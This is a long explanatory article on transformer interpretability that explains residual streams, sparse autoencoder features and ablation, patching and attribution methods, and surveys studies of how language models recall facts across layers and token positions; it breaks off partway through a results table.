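# How features in early and late layers of a transformer jointly produce an output token

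## Features, layers, token positions and the answer token

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chatbots build answers by repeating this step. If the text is "The capital city of China is", a competent model puts nearly all the probability on "Beijing". In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this probability at 97% for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Their prompt began with three solved examples (the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia) and ended with the words about China.

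A transformer computes many intermediate numbers between the prompt and the answer. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, can split these numbers into features, which are patterns that are active on few inputs and often match a recognisable concept, such as China or capital cities. Even a short prompt activates many features, in both the first and last layers and at different words, such as "China" and "is". Which features, at which layers and positions, contribute to the answer? Does each make a fixed contribution to "Beijing", or does its effect depend on the others? Most of the evidence comes from small open models and from facts about as simple as this one.

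### From six words to a score for "Beijing"

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. Assuming one token per word, the example prompt has six: "The", "capital", "city", "of", "China", "is". A lookup table, the embedding, turns each token into a vector, which in Gemma 2 2B is a list of 2,304 numbers. The six vectors then pass side by side through the model's 26 layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

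Attention moves information from one token position to another. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head computes, for position t, a weighted mix of the vectors at t and at earlier positions:

head output at t = Σ (over j ≤ t) weight(t, j) · x(j) · W

The weights add up to 1, and the matrix W determines what part of each vector the head copies. Because j never exceeds t, information moves only forwards through the prompt. The head can therefore copy information from "China" to the later token "is", but not to the earlier token "capital".

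An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The nonlinearity lets the MLP respond to a combination, such as China and capital city, in a way that is not the sum of its responses to the two parts.

Neither part of a layer overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it. After the last layer, L, the vector at position t is therefore a sum:

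x(L, t) = embedding(t) + Σ (over layers ℓ = 1 … L) [ attention output(ℓ, t) + MLP output(ℓ, t) ]

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) centres its account of transformers on this running sum, called the residual stream. The paper analyses toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, but the sum is part of the transformer architecture, so large models have it too. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it by adding its negative, so a contribution from layer 2 can still be there at the end, alongside one from layer 25.

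To predict the next token the model uses only the final vector at the last token, here "is". A matrix called the unembedding holds one column u(w) for every token w in the vocabulary, and the score of w, its logit, is a dot product:

logit(w) = x(L, last) · u(w)

The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Since the final vector is a sum and the dot product is linear, the logit of "Beijing" is also a sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it as one term for each attention head, one for each MLP and one for the embedding of the last token. Models rescale the vector just before the unembedding by a factor that depends on the whole vector, so the split is exact only if that factor is held fixed.

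Adding 10 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. In the measurement by Deng and colleagues, "Beijing" had a probability of 97% and the runner-up, the fragment "Be", had 0.38%, so their logits differed by about 5.5 (the natural logarithm of 97/0.38). The same change in a logit also has less effect on a probability that is already near 100%. Raising one logit by 1 with the others fixed takes a token from 50% to 73%, but from 97% only to about 99%. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) therefore recommends measuring the logit difference between two candidate answers, partly because this also reveals components that work against the right answer.

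### What a feature is

The individual entries of these vectors rarely mean anything on their own. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from two hypotheses about why: a network represents a concept as a direction in its activation space, and it fits in more concepts than that space has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to one another.

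If so, one should be able to learn a dictionary of directions from data. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard tool. It is a small network that rebuilds an activation vector x from a few entries of a large dictionary:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ + b + ε

vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is its strength on this input (zero for nearly all features), b is a constant vector, and ε is the error, the part of x that the dictionary misses. In the basic design, fᵢ = max(0, kᵢ · x + cᵢ), where training sets the vector kᵢ and the number cᵢ along with the directions. Training penalises the size of the error and the total strength of the active features. The penalty on total strength keeps most strengths at zero.

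Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving at most 35% in the error term ε. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, put the error at 1–15% of the variance. Ferrando and colleagues cite a finding that SAE errors shift next-token probabilities much more than random noise does. An explanation of an answer in terms of features therefore covers only what the dictionary captured. A different dictionary for the same model may also capture it differently. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, found that the measured importance of comparable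 features changed with how the SAE was trained.

Each layer usually has its own dictionary of features, so identifying one occurrence of a feature takes three coordinates: the layer, the token position, and the feature's index in that layer's dictionary. Deng and colleagues store feature strengths this way, with a table of token positions by features for each layer. The example prompt has six tokens, so with 26 layers and 16,384 features per layer, the tables have about 2.6 million entries, nearly all of them zero. Sharing an index doesn't make features in different layers related, so feature 500 at layer 3 and feature 500 at layer 4 should be treated as unrelated unless someone shows a connection.

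A feature's token position limits how it can affect the answer. The model applies the unembedding only to the vector at the last token, "is", so a feature that fires at "China" cannot add to the "Beijing" logit directly. It can affect the answer only through an attention head that carries information from "China" to "is". A feature that fires at "is" can also add to the logit directly.

What a dictionary was trained on also affects whether its features' contributions can be added across layers. Deng and colleagues use SAEs for the residual stream. The stream at layer 20 still contains most of what it held at layer 10, so the features from those two layers largely describe the same running sum, and adding their contributions would count things twice. Marks and colleagues also train SAEs on the separate outputs of attention and of MLPs, and the contributions of those features can be added across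 layers. The same is true for transcoders, which are dictionaries that predict an MLP's output from its input, and for cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs of several layers.

### Removing, strengthening, replacing and estimating

Ablation removes a feature's contribution during a run and measures what happens to the output. Cho and colleagues subtract the feature from the residual stream and let the rest of the model run on:

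x′ = x − fᵢvᵢ,  Δlogit(w) = logit(w) after ablation − logit(w) before

A negative Δlogit for "Beijing" means that the feature had been supporting that answer. Setting an ordinary neuron to zero is a crude test because zero may be an unusual value for it. Zero is the normal value for an SAE feature, and *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) defends setting features to zero by arguing that a feature is nonzero only when it makes the activation differ from its average.

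The procedure varies between papers. Cho and colleagues' subtraction leaves the error ε in place. Deng and colleagues edit the features and then replace the activation at each layer with the SAE's reconstruction, which drops ε. The measured change may then include the effect of losing ε, unless the comparison run drops it too.

Amplification goes the other way and makes a feature stronger than the prompt made it. Deng and colleagues raise the strength by a proportion α, the steering strength, of the highest value they had recorded for that feature:

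x′ = x + α · max(fᵢ) · vᵢ

Researchers apply both operations to whole groups of features, for instance to replace China with Nigeria in the model's answer. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) compared the logit changes that each feature causes in many contexts and found that, for most features, no single fixed pattern described them. An amplification result from one prompt therefore may not carry over to another.

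Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a different run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure, which for the present example goes like this. Run the model on "The capital city of Nigeria is" and save its activations; run it on the China prompt, but overwrite one chosen activation a with the saved value; then see how far the output moves from "Beijing" towards "Abuja". With M for the measure, such as the logit difference between those two answers, the effect is

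effect(a) = M(China run with a taken from the Nigeria run) − M(China run)

The comparison isolates the effect of the country more precisely than ablation does, because the two prompts differ only in the country. However, it can't show the effect of features that have the same value in both runs. For example, a feature that represents "the answer is a capital" could be essential and still show no effect.

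The direction of the swap also determines what it tests. Overwriting part of a good run with values from the other prompt tests whether that part is necessary for the answer, while copying part of the good run into the other run tests whether that part is sufficient to restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these are different questions. For example, if an answer needs both of two components, overwriting either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one does not recover it.

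Ablation and patching need a fresh run for every feature they test, which is slow when there are hundreds of thousands. Attribution replaces the run with a linear estimate. For a feature at the last token the simplest version multiplies strength by alignment with the answer, fᵢ (vᵢ · u(w)), and this gives the feature's direct contribution to the logit of w if one ignores the final rescaling. To include effects that pass through later layers, Marks and colleagues use the gradient, the rate at which M changes as fᵢ changes:

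estimated effect = (∂M/∂fᵢ) · (new value of fᵢ − old value of fᵢ)

For ablation, the new value is zero. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every feature at once. In Pythia-70M, it matched the true effects well except in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where it was too low. Marks and colleagues corrected this by averaging the gradient over ten steps between the old value and the new. Comparisons between early and late features therefore depend on which version was used, since the single-gradient version underestimates the early ones.

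The logit lens treats an intermediate vector as if it were the final one. It multiplies the residual stream after layer ℓ by the unembedding, x(ℓ, t) · u(w), and shows which token the model would favour if all later layers were skipped. It also works on a single feature direction, vᵢ · u(w). Cho and colleagues applied it to features that fire on one word. For 89% of these, the top-scoring token was that word, compared with 12% for features with mixed meanings.

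The logit lens assumes that middle layers use the same directions for the same things as the last layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions on the open model families BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that representations drift between layers even in models where it seems to work. So an unreadable result at an early layer is weak evidence that the layer holds nothing relevant.

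### An example with invented numbers

Suppose three features are active at the last token, "is", each from a dictionary trained on its own layer's MLP output. The numbers below are invented and leave out the final rescaling. Each feature's contribution to an output token's logit is the feature's strength times the alignment of its direction with that token's column of the unembedding.

| At the last token | Layer | Strength | Added to "Beijing" | Added to "Shanghai" |
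|---|---|---|---|---|
| China feature | 8 | 4 | 4 × 0.25 = 1.0 | 4 × 0.25 = 1.0 |
| Capital-city feature | 17 | 6 | 6 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 0 |
| Beijing feature | 24 | 10 | 10 × 0.4 = 4.0 | 0 |
| Everything else | | | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Logit | | | 14.0 | 9.0 |

Assuming for now that nothing else changes, removing the capital-city feature lowers the "Beijing" logit from 14 to 11 and its lead over "Shanghai" from 5 to 2. If these were the only two candidates, the probability of "Beijing" would drop from 99.3% to 88%. Removing the China feature instead lowers both logits by 1, so the lead stays at 5 and the probability does not change, even though the feature adds to the "Beijing" logit.

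The assumption that nothing else changes is safest for features in the last layers. The China feature is at layer 8, so removing it can change what many later layers compute. Suppose the MLP at layer 24 responds partly to the China direction, and that removing the China feature lowers the Beijing feature's strength from 10 to 6 and its contribution to the "Beijing" logit from 4.0 to 2.4. The removal then lowers the logit by 2.6 in total, with 1.0 from the China feature's direct effect and 1.6 from its downstream effect through the Beijing feature.

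Removing only the Beijing feature causes a loss of 4.0. The two separate losses add up to 6.6, but removing both features in the same run causes a loss of 5.0, because the separate tests count 1.6 of the loss twice. Measuring the joint effect therefore requires a run with both features removed.

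## How a fact travels from the subject words to the last token

In the invented example, a China feature was already active at "is", so an attention head must have copied information there from "China", one position earlier. The layer where this copying happens determines which features at "China" can still change the answer.

### Position, depth and the attention layers that remain

Ablating a feature that is active after layer ℓ at position t changes the residual stream at t by δ = −fᵢvᵢ. If t comes before the last position T, this change can affect the logits at T only if attention heads in layers ℓ + 1 to L copy information from t to T, either directly or through a position in between.

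After the last layer, no attention heads remain to move information between tokens. A feature that the last MLP of Gemma 2 2B adds at "China" therefore has exactly zero effect on the prediction after "is", however strong the feature is. A feature at "is" has a direct path to the logits from every layer.

A simplified formula covers both cases. It holds the attention weights fixed, counts only direct copies from t to T, and ignores the responses of later layers and the final rescaling:

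t before T: Δlogit(w) = Σ (over heads h in layers ℓ+1 … L) weight_h(T, t) · (δ W_h) · u(w)

t = T: Δlogit(w) = δ · u(w) + the same sum with t = T

The sum has fewer terms when the feature is in a later layer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a feature at "China" keeps a strength of 4 from layer 8 to the end. Two heads copy it to "is", one in layer 17 with an attention weight of 0.6 and one in layer 21 with a weight of 0.2. Each head turns the feature's direction into one whose alignment with the "Beijing" column is 0.5. Removing the feature after layer 8 then lowers the "Beijing" logit by 4 × 0.6 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.6. Removing it after layer 18 lowers the logit by only 0.4, because the first head has already copied it, and removing it after layer 21 has no effect. The feature is equally strong in all three tests, so finding no effect in a late layer at "China" is not evidence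 that the model never used the feature.

In a real model, the attention weights also depend on features. A head computes weight(T, t) by comparing the query, a vector from position T, with the key, a vector from position t. A feature at "China" can therefore affect the answer in a second way, by changing how much a head copies from that position.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, measured such a path for grammar rather than facts. They studied how Pythia-1b, a 16-layer open model, chooses "is" after "The key to the cabinet" but "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Their circuit has ten MLP neurons at the subject noun in layers 1 to 12, one attention head in layer 13, and eight neurons at the last token in layers 14 and 15. (Like the other studies below, they number layers from 0, so 15 is the last.) Replacing these components'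 activations with their averages removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb. Swapping in their activations from the other sentence moved the preference 83% of the way to that sentence's verb. The head alone accounted for 67% and 68% on these measures.

The neat division by layer partly reflects how Yao and colleagues searched. They first found that the head in layer 13 carried most of the signal, then looked for neurons before and after it. A head in layer 15 and some neurons at the preposition also contribute. The division also shifted during training. After about 2,000 steps, the model already handled agreement well, but two heads in layer 15 did most of the copying, and the head in layer 13 became the most important only later. Training determines which layer makes the transfer, up to the last layer where the architecture allows it.

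### The three-step account of recall

Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, here China, capital and Beijing. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked which activations lead the model from the first two to the third. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs. The first run uses the normal prompt. The second adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which makes the right answer much less likely. The third repeats the noisy run but restores one activation, at layer ℓ and position t, to its normal value:

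effect(ℓ, t) = P(answer | noisy run with the activation at ℓ, t restored) − P(answer | noisy run)

Averaged over many prompts, the effect was large at the subject's last token, mainly in MLPs in earlier layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that these MLPs store factual associations.

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the test on 17 models. They used 100 prompts that the models answered correctly and set the noise to three times the standard deviation of the subject embeddings. GPT-2 XL, an older 48-layer model, showed the pattern that Meng and colleagues had described. A follow-up test called severing restores the activation but holds either the MLP outputs or the attention outputs at their noisy values. In GPT-2 XL, severing the MLP layers with the most concentrated effects removed about 70% of the restoration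 effect, compared with 31% for the attention layers.

Causal tracing tests sufficiency, which weakens the claim about storage. Restoring the clean vector at the subject's last token in layer 5, for example, gives every later layer at that position a better input. A large effect therefore shows that the information at layer 5 was enough for the rest of the network to find the answer, but not that the weights of layer 5 contain the fact.

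Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, tested how information moves between tokens. Their method, attention knockout, sets weight(T, j) to zero for chosen positions j, such as the subject's tokens, in several neighbouring layers. The activations at the subject stay the same, but the last token can't copy from them in those layers. Blocking attention to the subject made the right answer much less likely in the middle layers but had little effect in the last ones, so the transfer of information about the subject takes place in the middle layers.

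"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" (Geva et al., 2023) describes recall in three steps. In "The capital city of China is", early MLPs first enrich the vector at "China" with things the model associates with the country, perhaps its continent, language and capital. Attention also brings information about the relation (that the prompt asks for a capital) to the last token, "is". Later attention heads at "is" then extract the matching attribute from the vector at "China" and add their output to the other contributions at "is".

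Later work has largely supported the order of these steps, but it also found that the first step often needs early attention as well as MLPs.

### From "Michael" and "Jordan" to one entity

Many subjects are longer than one token, and often no single token identifies them. In "Michael Jordan", "Michael" doesn't determine a sport, and "Jordan" could be a country. The model has to combine the two tokens before it can look up the sport, and since information moves only forwards, it can do so only at "Jordan" or later.

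*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) describes an idealised version of the process. An attention head copies a "Michael" feature to the position of "Jordan". At that position, the first matrix of an MLP combines the two features into a "Michael Jordan" feature, and the MLP's nonlinearity suppresses weak or partial matches. The second matrix then adds associated features, such as "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player".

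With invented numbers, let both name features have strength 1, and let one hidden unit of the MLP compute

h = max(0, Michael + Jordan − 1.5)

h is 0.5 if both features are present and 0 if only one is. The second matrix stores output directions for this unit, and the MLP multiplies them by h and adds the result to the stream. The prompt contains no mention of basketball, so the association comes from the weights, and the combined name only triggers it.

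Beckmann calls the first operation feature combination and the second feature recall. The difficulty is that any matrix multiplication fits either description. One can read it column by column, as many inputs that together produce one output, or row by row, as one input that brings up many outputs. He therefore proposes a measure for each output feature k, where w_ik is the weight from input feature i:

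CR_k = largest |w_ik| / Σ (over i) |w_ik|

A value near 1 would suggest recall, because a single input accounts for most of the result, and a low value would suggest combination. The paper is conceptual and does not apply the measure to a trained model. It is still unclear whether recall and combination separate cleanly in practice.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how Pythia 2.8B, a larger relative of the model in the grammar study, names the sport an athlete plays. The 1,500 athletes played baseball, basketball or American football. Each prompt began with the example that Tiger Woods plays golf, and the team kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%.

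In the first stage, attention in layers 0 and 1 combines the parts of the name at its last token. Ablating attention in either layer severely impaired the lookup. For two-token names, the combined representation is close to the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector. These two kinds of vector lie in different directions, so "Duncan" as a first name remains distinct from "Duncan" as a surname. The last token now represents the whole name, but a linear readout still recovers the sport poorly.

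The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 then do most of the lookup. To follow it, the team used the model's own weights to read the sport from the residual stream. Head L16H20 in layer 16 copies from the name to the last token, so they multiplied its matrix W by the unembedding columns for the three sports. Applied at the last name token, this readout classified 98% of the athletes correctly at layer 16 and about 90% at layer 6, compared with about 33% for guessing. Accuracy had largely levelled off by layer 8. Replacing all attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages did little damage, which supports the idea that the model first gathers the name and then looks it up.

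With both simplifications, the readout and the averaged attention, accuracy was 85% when the lookup stopped at layer 6 and rose gradually to as much as 94% as it included more MLPs. So the lookup looks more like several MLPs each contributing a part than a single MLP retrieving the entry for Michael Jordan, as in the idealised example. The team guesses that MLPs after layer 6 mostly strengthen a sport signal that is already present.

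The sport was also readable, with slightly lower accuracy, when the input contained only a start marker and the athlete's name. The model therefore looks up the sport without needing a question about it, as the three-step account predicts. A basketball feature can be active at "Jordan" even when the prompt has nothing to do with sport.

L16H20 affects the answer by two routes. At the last token, it copies the sport directly from the name. At the last name token, it mostly attends to that same position and adds its output there, and several later heads then copy that output to the last token. L21H9, the second most important head in the task, got a large part of what it copied from this output. A contribution added at the name as late as layer 16 can therefore still affect the answer.

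The selection of athletes probably makes these results look somewhat cleaner than they are. The team started with several thousand athletes, and some may have passed the 50% filter through lucky guesses. The study also covers a single relation with only three possible answers.

### Separate places for subject, relation and answer

If recall works in these steps, the subject and the relation should matter at their own tokens in the early layers, and the answer should appear at the last token in later layers. Wang and Xu (2025), in *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, tested this in Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b, two open models with 32 layers each. They added noise to the subject's tokens, the relation's tokens, or both, and then restored one activation at a time. Each activation's subject score measured how well restoring it repaired the damage from noise in the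 subject. Its relation score measured the same for noise in the relation, and its object score for noise in both.

Subject scores were high almost only at the subject's tokens, relation scores almost only at the relation's tokens, and object scores only at the last token. Wang and Xu used the average curves to assign the subject to layers 0 to 14, the relation to layers 0 to 10, and the object to layers 15 to 31. The relation's range ends before the subject's, which fits the order Geva and colleagues proposed, though these curves don't have sharp boundaries.

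Word order made little difference. The scores stayed at their own tokens in both "The capital of China is" and "Given China, its capital is", even though the relation could have spread into the subject's position in the first prompt, because only there can heads at "China" copy information from "capital".

A second experiment swapped activations between prompts. For example, one could take the activations at "France" from a prompt about an unrelated relation, such as its currency, and put them in place of those at "China" in the capital prompt. If the vectors carry the subject and little else, the model should answer "Paris". Wang and Xu ran such swaps on six kinds of fact in both word orders and counted how often the model gave the answer that the swap called for:

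| Activations swapped | Country–capital, relation first | Range over all six kinds of fact |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 97.1% | 92.4–97.3% |
| Relation | 93.6% | 92.3–94.9% |
| Subject and relation | 91.1% | 88.5–92.7% |
| Object (at the last token) | 100% | 99.1–100% |

The nearly perfect score for the object is partly built into the test, because its range includes the final vector at the last token, which alone determines the logits. The other results are more informative. A subject vector from a prompt with a different relation still produced the right capital, which suggests that the vector contains many of the subject's attributes, or at least enough information for later layers to retrieve them. The swaps replace whole activation vectors, so they can't show which features inside the vectors cause these results.

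The experiment also used only facts that the model answered correctly with both word orders, which left 155 of 253 country–capital pairs for Mistral-7b and 168 for Llama2-7b.

### Early attention and one-token subjects

The role of attention in the early layers varies between model families. In restoration tests by Choe and colleagues, the largest early effects in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B came from the MLPs at the subject's last token. Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on it also had large effects from early attention, concentrated around layer 4.

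Their other tests gave conflicting results about how much this attention matters. Severing the most influential attention layers reduced the restoration effect by only 8% in the Qwen model and not at all in the DeepSeek model, while severing the MLP layers reduced it by 84% in both. Choe and colleagues argue that this test is too weak because information can flow around a severed attention layer. In a stronger test, they set all attention outputs, or all MLP outputs, to zero at the subject's last token for five layers in a row. They then counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens matched words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Blocking early attention this way substantially reduced the number of matches in the Qwen-based models.

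They conclude that Qwen-based models store much of their factual knowledge in early attention. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that these models need early attention in addition to MLPs, because severing the MLPs had about as much effect as it did in LLaMA. The restoration results for other sizes of Qwen also show contributions from both. The difference between model families has exceptions too. GPT-2 Large also showed early attention effects, LLaMA-3.2-3B lost accuracy mainly when early attention was blocked, and one of the DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results.

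The difference seems to come with the base model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B, which is built on a LLaMA model, behaves like LLaMA, while most of its Qwen-based relatives behave like Qwen. Differences in MLP size, the number and type of attention heads, and vocabulary did not explain the pattern.

Early attention joins the tokens of a name in the athlete study, but this can't fully explain why the Qwen-based models rely more on early attention than the GPT models do. Choe and colleagues tested 100 prompts whose subjects were a single token, so there was nothing to join, and the Qwen-based models still relied more on early attention.

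In the same experiment, the effect increased at the token immediately after a one-token subject in all four models tested, which suggests that some recall happens there. Choe and colleagues suggest that a longer name gives the model several positions in which to build up knowledge, while with a short name this work continues at the next word. They did not test this explanation directly. In the running example, "China" is probably a single token, and it is followed by "is", the last token of the prompt. Part of the lookup may therefore take place at the last token, where features have a direct path to the logits, and a test at "China" alone would miss it.

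### Features for known and unknown entities

The results so far concern whole layers, heads and activation vectors. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found individual SAE features at an entity's last token that affect recall. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then gave every feature i a separation score:

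score(i) = share of known entities at which i is active − share of unknown entities at which i is active

A second score with the signs reversed picks out features for unknown entities. Some features were active almost only on one group. The best known-entity feature is active on "Michael Jordan", and the best unknown-entity feature on the misspelled "Michael Joordan". In Gemma 2 2B, separation between the two groups improved through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. The features that worked best across all four types of entity were also in the middle layers. These features depend on the whole name, which fits the idea that the model must first assemble the name at its last token.

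The features affect later attention. Heads in layers 18 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, which copy attributes to the prompt's last token, attend more strongly to known entities than to unknown ones. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-entity direction at the last token of a known entity, these heads attended to that entity less. Adding the known-entity direction had the opposite effect. This is the second of the two ways an early feature can influence the answer. Less of the attribute reaches the prompt's last token, though it may still be present at the subject's position.

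In the chat version of the model, strengthening the unknown-entity feature made it refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly and sometimes made the model invent an answer, such as a birth date for a player who does not exist. The size of these changes calls for some caution because the added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream vector, far outside normal operation. In the refusal experiment, the researchers also steered the tokens that mark the end of the question, so only the attention experiment, where they changed just the entity's last token, isolates the effect of steering at the entity. They found similar effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, though the effects on refusals were weaker.

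### A multi-step fact in Claude 3 Sonnet

Some facts require intermediate answers. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". To answer "Sacramento", the model needs to connect Bryant to the Los Angeles Lakers, the Lakers to California, and California to its capital. Using their dictionary of about one million middle-layer features, the researchers measured each feature's effect on the logit of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany", the model's most likely alternative among one-token capitals.

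The five features with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. Three of them represent steps that the prompt doesn't mention. By the rule derived above, if one of these features affected the output from a position before "is", attention in the second half of the model must have carried that effect to the last token.

Strong activation was a poor guide to a feature's importance. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation across the prompt, California 97th and Los Angeles 162nd. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attribution. Across all active features in the case studies, attribution and ablation effects had a correlation of 0.8. That is good enough to choose which features to ablate, but estimates for individual features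 can still be far off because the linear estimate ignores how later layers respond when a feature is fully removed.

A second prompt was used to test whether these features were specific to the question or merely related to the topic. It asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, with "Boston" as the expected answer. The Kobe Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles features now had little effect, as expected if the model uses them to find a state capital.

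Another example shows features at different stages in the same layer. The prompt has John say that he wants to be alone and ends with "John feels", and the model prefers "sad" to "happy". One of the two most important features represents a wish to be alone and is active from "alone" onwards. The other represents sadness and is active on "John feels". Halfway through the network, the model has therefore already formed part of the answer at the last token, while the more literal feature, the wish to be alone, still contributes.

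Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant prompt "somewhat cherry-picked". With other baseline answers, the top features sometimes concerned trivia questions or places in general. On some other prompts, they found mostly features for the input words or the output and none for intermediate steps, possibly because those steps happened before or after the middle layer. Features from a single layer also can't show the order in which the model arrived at the Lakers, California and Sacramento. Researchers needed dictionaries at every layer to trace that order, as they later did from Dallas through Texas to Austin.

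## What early and late features each do to the output

Removing the middle-layer Kobe Bryant feature in Claude 3 Sonnet changed the logit of "Sacramento", but that change combines the feature's direct effect on the logit with its effect through later layers. The feature's layer and the token position where it fires limit how large each effect can be.

### Splitting a feature's total effect

Suppose feature i is active at the last token after layer ℓ, with strength fᵢ and direction vᵢ. Removing it changes the final vector at that token in two ways. The vector loses fᵢvᵢ, and layers ℓ + 1 to L may now add something different from what they added before. For an output token w, this gives:

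direct effect = −fᵢ (vᵢ · u(w)) / σ

downstream effect = Σ (over layers m = ℓ+1 … L) [change in attention output(m) + change in MLP output(m)] · u(w) / σ

total effect = direct effect + downstream effect

Here σ is the divisor in the model's final rescaling, often the root mean square of the vector's entries. It is held fixed at its value from the normal run. A feature at an earlier token, such as "China", has only a downstream effect.

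Early and late features can both affect the output directly, but an early feature can also act through many more later components. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a feature after the second layer can change what 24 later layers compute, while removing one after the 25th can change only one.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured the direct and total effects of whole attention and MLP layers in a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a baseball player plays. For the direct effect, they multiplied a layer's output at the last token by the unembedding. For the total effect, they replaced that output with outputs from other prompts and ran the rest of the model. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, while the effects of very late layers were almost entirely direct. For layers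 in between, the total effect was often smaller than the direct effect, because later layers partly compensated for the replaced output.

In a real ablation, σ changes as well. In the first section's invented example, the direct effect of removing the China feature left "Beijing" 5 ahead of "Shanghai". If the removal also made σ 5% smaller, the lead would grow to about 5.3, even with the outputs of all later layers unchanged. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports a real case in Pythia-160M, where an attention head was so late that its removal could affect no later component except the final normalisation. Setting the head's output to zero sometimes increased the logit difference even though the head's direct effect was positive.

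### Removing features that stand for one word

Cho and colleagues measured how the effects of individual SAE features change with depth. They chose features that stand for a single word, such as "Manhattan" or "triangle", so it would be clear which output token to check when they removed a feature.

They had two ways of finding such features. The first uses the 20 tokens that activate a feature most. A feature qualifies if the second-strongest activation is at least 30% below the strongest, at least 60% of the tokens are forms of the same word, and the top token is a complete word. This method found almost no such features in LlamaScope, a set of SAEs for Llama models, because a conversion step had altered how strongly its features activate.

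For the ablations, Cho and colleagues therefore used a second method, which ignores activations and compares a feature's direction with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. A feature qualified if its best match had a cosine similarity above 0.2 and the gap between its best and second-best matches was in the top 1% for that layer.

Cho and colleagues then ran each model on 4,096 passages of web text, each 128 tokens long. They subtracted each chosen feature from the residual stream wherever it was active and averaged Δlogit for the feature's own token over those positions. They dropped features active at fewer than five positions. For each remaining feature, they chose random controls from the same dictionary with an average strength within a factor of two of the feature's own. They removed the controls at the same positions and measured the same token's logit.

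Seven combinations of model and dictionary covered all or nearly all of a model's layers, for a total of 208 layers tested. In 178 of them, removing the single-word features lowered their tokens' logits significantly more than removing the controls did, after correcting for the number of tests. Most of the 30 exceptions were in Gemma-3-1B, the smallest of these models, where only 9 of 26 layers showed this effect with Google's GemmaScope dictionaries.

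Because the controls were matched for strength, the effects of single-word features cannot be explained by strong firing alone. Even among the weakest quarter of features, those for single words had larger effects than their controls. However, the detection method may select directions that already point at the token. Under the logit lens, most single-word features favour their own word, so the direct-effect formula alone predicts some loss.

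Cho and colleagues tested this with control features whose directions were as close as possible to the same token's embedding. The single-word features still had significantly larger effects in eight of the nine layers tested, but the controls were often poorly matched because few other features point so closely at a token. In layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B (counting from 0), removing a single-word feature lowered the token's logit by 1.91 on average, and removing one of these controls lowered it by 1.32, so much of the effect in that layer may come from the direction alone.

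For the two smaller Gemma models, Cho and colleagues compared the first quarter of the layers with the last quarter. Two of the rows are for BatchTopK SAEs, which keep only the strongest activations across a batch of text.

| Model and dictionary | Mean Δlogit, earliest quarter | Mean Δlogit, latest quarter | Downstream disruption, earliest quarter | Downstream disruption, latest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
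| Gemma-2-2B, GemmaScope | −0.020 | −0.262 | 29k | 4k |
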